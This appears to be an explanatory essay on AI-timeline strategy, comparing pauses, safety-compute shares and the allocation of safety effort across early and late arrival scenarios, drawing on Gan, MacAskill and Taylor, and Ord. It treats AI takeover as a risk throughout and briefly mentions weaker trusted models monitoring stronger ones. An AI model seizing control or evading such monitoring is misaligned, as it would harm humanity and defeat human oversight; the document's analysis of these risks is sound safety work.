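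A short pause lowers the risk if the knowledge gained in a month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the current model's monthly hazard. At the start of the takeoff, that product is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and the current model's monthly hazard is 0.002. By month 16, the monthly hazard exceeds the product, because the current model is already dangerous and most of the hazard has passed.

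Gan's main policy is to learn first. For a year the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger AI. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original eighteen-month path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

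The 75% and the 8% are based on different assumptions about how productive safety research is. The 75% uses Gan's central value, while the 8% uses 69% of that value, the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the monthly hazard under a chosen limit. At the central value, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe.

The 8%, like the 75%, rests on judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project thought outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a twelve-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. Any doubt about either judgement applies to the 8% too.

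Gan also tries lower values for the productivity of safety research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under four rules that each delay some stage of development by up to a year. Gan rescales the hazards so that the chance at full speed is 75% in every column.

| Rule | Central productivity | A quarter of it | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed shares of computing power for safety and customers, with little left for capability research | 16% | 60% | 80% |
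| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Researchers may use only older models to develop new ones | 68% | 87% | 92% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the first and last rules make a catastrophe more likely, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. The pauses still help slightly, because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits, and the laboratory then gets through the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that rushing through a step is no more dangerous than taking it slowly.

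### Why later could be worse

If rushing does add danger, a pause can backfire. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. McAleese adds that cheap, plentiful chips would let more organisations build dangerous AI, including some too small to employ safety staff. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer. Humanity would then face a state hazard, lasting as long as people had the hardware, instead of a single dangerous step.

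In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor give further reasons. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still if China took the lead. Today's models also learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would be. AI that arrives in 2045 may be trained in a less favourable way. And a longer wait leaves more time for a great-power war or an engineered pandemic to happen before advanced AI can help prevent it.

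MacAskill and Taylor still think AI takeover is probably less likely if AI arrives later, because safety research would have had more years to grow and the takeoff would probably be slower. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and they expect software, the fastest of these, to be automated first. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and lets developers use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

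This argument is strongest if AI arrives late because it is hard to build, since the same difficulty would slow the takeoff. It is much weaker if a war or a temporary ban delays AI while chips pile up. An early arrival is probably more dangerous on balance, but the danger depends as much on the reason for a delay as on its length.

### Probability times leverage

The effort each scenario gets should be proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario is the real one. Early AI could therefore be more dangerous and still not merit most of the effort. With a 20% chance of arrival within five years, early scenarios merit half the effort only if effort on them does four times as much good as effort on the other scenarios, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. The table gives the share for other cases.

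| Chance of early arrival | Equal leverage | Twice the leverage | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

These shares are the best split if each doubling of the effort on a scenario brings the same extra benefit. If returns never diminished, all the effort should go to the scenario with the highest product. The shares describe the effort of a whole field, so someone joining it should look at what others are already doing and work on the scenario that has less than its share.

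People who favour working on early scenarios argue that few others are preparing for them, that the companies and techniques involved would be much like today's, and that a higher risk leaves more to reduce. The last point is easy to overstate, since effort would achieve nothing if early AI had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody could change that.

MacAskill and Taylor answer that a later arrival leaves more time to gather people, money and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so each extra researcher might add less.

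### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They point out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends partly on how well the future would go without one, so prevention achieves less if a small group would then seize power. They each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them to estimate the relative value of a future without an AI takeover. Taylor's guesses come first in each cell.

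| Chance of avoiding | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Other global catastrophes | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Failures to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Relative value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

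Both rate 2035 highest. They think an arrival in 2027 carries a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power in the United States, and that China is more likely to be ahead by 2045. They put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage, but offer no evidence for that figure, which is the main reason for rating 2045 below 2035. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

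By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. If the researcher also thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely as the 2027 one, the required cut would be 2.6 to 3.1 points.

MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once may well reach the lower figure, and so should concentrate on early scenarios. They think donors should focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people and start new organisations. They tentatively direct work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk, such as preventing coups, towards 2045. This work helps only if AI does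 not take over, which they think is more likely with a later arrival.

They admit that estimates made on another day could have put 2027 ahead, and say their main point is that the calculation should include the value of the future. They wrote in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now about one year away, which further weakens the case for funding work on that scenario if the money has to pay for hiring and training.

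### Hedging without betting everything

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because humanity is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone further and bet on an early date, though he says it is hard to know everything they are working on.

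Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and start influencing people. He thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, it keeps half. Their estimates of the book's value differ by a factor of only 1.6, even though they disagree a good deal about dates. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, Ord guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time. He thinks people probably undervalue projects such as founding a research field, training students and building an organisation.

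Work done now is also more valuable when fewer people are doing it, as Ord acknowledges, and this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. One reader who replied to him agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early scenarios. The reader put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that work aimed at early dates is more useful in late scenarios than work aimed at late dates is in early ones. A method for monitoring today's models may still be useful in 2035, but a ten-year training programme would hardly help in 2028.

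MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, because research aimed at early dates also builds a community that can later work on other problems. But they warn that some work for late scenarios can't wait. For instance, China may lead in AI by 2045, and a strong group of safety researchers there will take many years to develop.

The reader and Ord may want to divide effort in fairly similar ways. Early scenarios get two-thirds of the effort if early arrival has a 50% chance and twice the leverage, and half if it has a 20% chance and four times the leverage. Either way, a substantial share remains for later dates.

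Another reader disputed Ord's claim that safety workers are already hedging strongly. This reader argued that too few of them try to slow AI down, and that many study problems they could solve in time only if AI arrives late. A field that constantly discusses the next two years may still be doing research that takes a decade.

### How "act as if it is soon" becomes "it is soon"

Suppose an organisation gives early arrival a 20% chance, believes that effort on it has four times the leverage, and therefore devotes half its work to it. A new employee sees half the staff preparing for 2028 and concludes that the organisation gives early arrival a 50% chance. The employee then applies the fourfold leverage to that 50% and decides that early scenarios deserve 80% of the effort. If colleagues follow this advice and the next recruit makes the same mistake, the share rises to 94%, even though nobody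 has learned anything new about AI.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. A ministry whose programmes take fifteen years may sensibly plan for the years around 2045, because those are the years it can influence. Its staff may then come to think an early arrival is unrealistic, although they chose 2045 for a different reason.

To prevent this, an organisation can state its probability separately from its plan, for example: "We give early arrival a 20% chance, and half our staff work on it because we think they can do four times as much good in that case." New evidence about how much good the staff can do should change the staffing but not the 20%.

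### False alarms and missed alarms

Ord argues against waiting until the date is clearer, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events begin, when only crude, hasty responses are left. In Gan's scenario, if the takeoff runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in its last three months, so a government that waits for proof could have very little time to act on it.

As a simple rule, preparing for early danger is worthwhile if the probability of that danger is above C/(C + M), where C is the loss from preparing unnecessarily and M is the net loss from failing to prepare when it was needed. If M is nine times as large as C, the threshold is 10%.

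M should include only the loss that a precaution would prevent, so a precaution doesn't pass the test just because human extinction is at stake. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that makes researchers use older models has a negative M, because on Gan's figures the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 92%.

Precautions also differ greatly in how much harm they do if the alarm is false. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI for now but build up the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This would do little harm if AI arrives late. If it arrives early, officials would still have to use their new powers in time, so this approach is less disruptive than a pause but protects less. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, described by the AI Futures Project,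 that asks the US government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing AI down. Having such tools ready would make a later pause easier without requiring one now.

A false alarm also damages credibility. Ord expects the press coverage of *AI 2027* to make some people dismiss warnings about AI when 2027 passes. If AI then arrives in 2035, the people who gave the warnings may have lost influence just when they need it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, and a dramatic warning would double the good that the people giving it can do in that case but reduce the good they can do after a late arrival by a quarter. If they could otherwise do the same amount of good in both cases, the expected gain and loss are equal (0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25).

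One reader of Ord's essay thought *AI 2027* should have used a later year, because the public will call it wrong when 2027 ends. Another thought it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it is less than 50% likely. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording still gives people a reason to prepare now, and reaching 2030 without an arrival would not prove it wrong.
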